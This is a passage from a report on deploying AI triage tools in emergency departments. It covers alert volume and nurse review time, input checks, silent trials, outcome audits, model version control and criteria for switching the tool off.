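How practical it is for a senior nurse to review each alert depends on the number of alerts. One hospital averaged about 104 visits per eight-hour shift in 2023. Suppose the triage nurse undertriages three of 100 patients in a shift, roughly the rate in the Californian records. The tool flags two of those three, along with some of the 97 patients who need no change, and a senior nurse spends three minutes on each alert.

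| Share of the 97 wrongly flagged | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Review time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 29% | 21 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 17% | 36 minutes |
| 25% | 24 | 2 | 8% | 78 minutes |

In the last row, the senior nurse finds nothing wrong in 12 of every 13 alerts and could easily start dismissing them without reading them. Alerts would also bunch together at busy times, when she has the least time to review them.

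Ashour and El-Banna's scenario looks milder. Over 100 such shifts, or 10,000 visits, it amounts to one fewer missed patient every three to eight shifts and about one extra false escalation every one or two shifts. But these are net differences from ordinary triage, so they don't show how many alerts staff would have to read.

Korom and colleagues report that red alerts in the Kenyan clinics appeared too often when parts of a patient's history were missing, so the clinics relaxed that rule but kept the alert for missing vital signs. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check before the clinician had finished writing, which led to a cycle of pop-ups. Even in the later study, 45% of visits initially produced a red alert. This fell to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid them, but triage staff could not stop for alerts even that often.

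Evidence that senior review leads to the right answer comes from research settings. In Riyadh, Alomari and colleagues asked an emergency consultant to assess patients for whom ChatGPT and the triage doctor disagreed, without revealing either decision. A department could copy this by having the senior nurse look at the patient before reading the tool's explanation. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that monitored patients remotely, two doctors reviewed the 17 cases in which the agent's rating was furthest from the human majority, and supported its more urgent rating in 88% to 94% of them. This is encouraging, but 17 extreme disagreements are weak evidence about the borderline cases that would produce most triage alerts.

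If the nurse and the tool make the same error, reviewing their disagreements won't catch it. The senior nurse can also be wrong. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) simulated a system that passed uncertain and disputed messages to people, but it assumed that those people always chose the right label, so it presents the result as an upper limit on what such a system could achieve.

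Nurses also need to feel free to disagree with the tool. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, which uses a machine-learning triage tool called KATE, managers worked with the nurses' union to assure staff that they had the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding it. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, a senior director said that the accuracy of ESI levels had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. That is the hospital's own figure, and other improvement projects were running at the same time. He also described a nurse who disagreed with KATE about a patient, who had a seizure 20 minutes later. After that, staff were "definitely sold". Such an experience can build trust in a useful tool, but it can also make nurses less willing to overrule a bad suggestion later.

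### Controlling what the tool receives

A tool should not suggest a level for the coughing man before it has his oxygen saturation, because that reading determines whether he is level 2 or level 3. Ordinary software can enforce this by checking that the necessary fields are complete. The department then does not have to rely on the model to detect missing information, which many models do badly.

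This safeguard must never delay care for someone who is obviously in danger. The nurse should answer the first ESI question herself and send a level 1 patient straight to treatment, regardless of what information the tool has. Extra questions also take time. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues estimate that collecting the additional information for the Singaporean score would take less than five minutes, but five minutes could double the length of a triage assessment.

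Fixed rules could take over part of the decision. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a live service in which nurses answer patients' messages. At first, a language model used a list of danger signs to judge whether each message was an emergency. The team then limited the model to picking out symptoms and background details, and used written rules to make the decision. Clinicians can add a rule without affecting the others. The over-escalation rate has been 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies. The service handles messages rather than patients at a hospital desk, but the same division of work would suit triage, where a rule could flag an oxygen saturation below 92% without a language model.

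Failures in tests suggest letting the tool abstain when its confidence is low and withholding patients' personal details from it. Abstention helps only if the tool's confidence figure reflects how likely it is to be right. Because some personal details are clinically relevant, a department could start by withholding only those that no triage rule uses.

### Silent trials on local patients

In a silent trial, a tool runs on live patients while staff can't see its output. This can reveal problems that don't show up in past records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. No patient's care depended on these predictions. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this,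 the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

Triage tools could have similar problems if, for example, live notes are shorter than the records used for testing, or vital signs reach the software late. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies of AI tools, eight of them live or prospective, and found that some tools did worse on new patients than on past records. The team behind the Singaporean score plans a six-month silent trial before nurses see any scores.

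Hospitals can also use the silent period to set the number of alerts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how staff in Manchester ran an X-ray tool in the background to decide which of its 124 possible findings should move a scan up the queue. They modelled how each choice would affect cancer detection and workload, and considered the delay to other patients' scans. An emergency department could similarly count the alerts a triage tool would have produced on its busiest Monday evening.

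The trial has to include enough seriously ill patients. In Wong and Wong's study, the system kept all 13 patients with the most severe illness out of the lowest categories. A tool that misses 20% of such cases would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time (0.8¹³), so a miss rate of 20% is hard to rule out. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, a trial would need about 300 such patients and no misses. If one visitor in 100 is that ill, this would take 30,000 visits, or about three months at the Hong Kong hospital.

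A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to advice. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues consider it impractical to randomise individual emergency patients, partly because of consent and delays. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead, and a hospital could similarly randomise nurses or shifts.

The Kenyan research also shows why such a trial should measure what happens to patients. In the earlier study, which covered 39,849 visits, independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers worked for the clinics or for OpenAI, which supplied the model. In the later randomised trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured the tool but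 could have been due to chance. A tool that reduces the errors reviewers find may bring patients only a small benefit, or none that a trial of about 9,000 people can detect.

### Monitoring, updates and switching off

After launch, the department should check what happened to patients at each triage level. If more patients at levels 3 to 5 go on to need intensive care than before, either nurses are missing more emergencies or the patients have changed. The audit should compare groups by sex, age, race and language, both overall and within common complaints, though small groups will need many months of data. It should also cover patients the tool never flagged, since they may have waited longer while others moved ahead.

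Incident reports are faster than an audit. In the Indian service, nurses can mark a message when the system has missed an emergency or raised a false alarm, which gives the team a running count of both. The count leaves out errors that nobody notices, so it can't replace the audit. For each report, the department needs a record of the tool's input, its suggestion, the triage levels the nurse assigned before and after seeing the suggestion, and the model version. The reports should also cover set-up errors, such as one in the Kenyan trial that temporarily gave the tool to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it.

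The model version should stay fixed until the hospital decides to change it. A proposal published by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, favours models with downloadable weights for triage, partly because an outside company can't change them unexpectedly. Korom and colleagues present the ease of swapping models as an advantage of the Kenyan tool, which it is if the new model is tested first. Before an update, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 500 local records, including past errors and counterfactual pairs, and have clinicians review every patient whose level becomes less urgent. It should also run the old version twice to see how many levels change without an update. The hospital should repeat the test after any change to the prompt or to the software that prepares the notes.

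The department should set the criteria for switching the tool off before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. No one appears to have published a test of such criteria for a triage tool. Suppose that before launch, nurses assigned levels 3 to 5 to an average of 20 patients a month who later needed critical care. If the department suspends the tool whenever this number reaches 25, chance alone will trigger a suspension about one month in six. With a threshold of 30, this will happen about once in four years. But if the tool raises the average to 30, the number has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold in any one month. A sensible compromise is to investigate at 25 and suspend at 30.

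Some failures should stop the tool at once, such as showing one patient's suggested level on another patient's record. The nurse in charge should be able to switch the tool off during a shift without waiting for a manager or the supplier, and the triage screen has to keep working without it.
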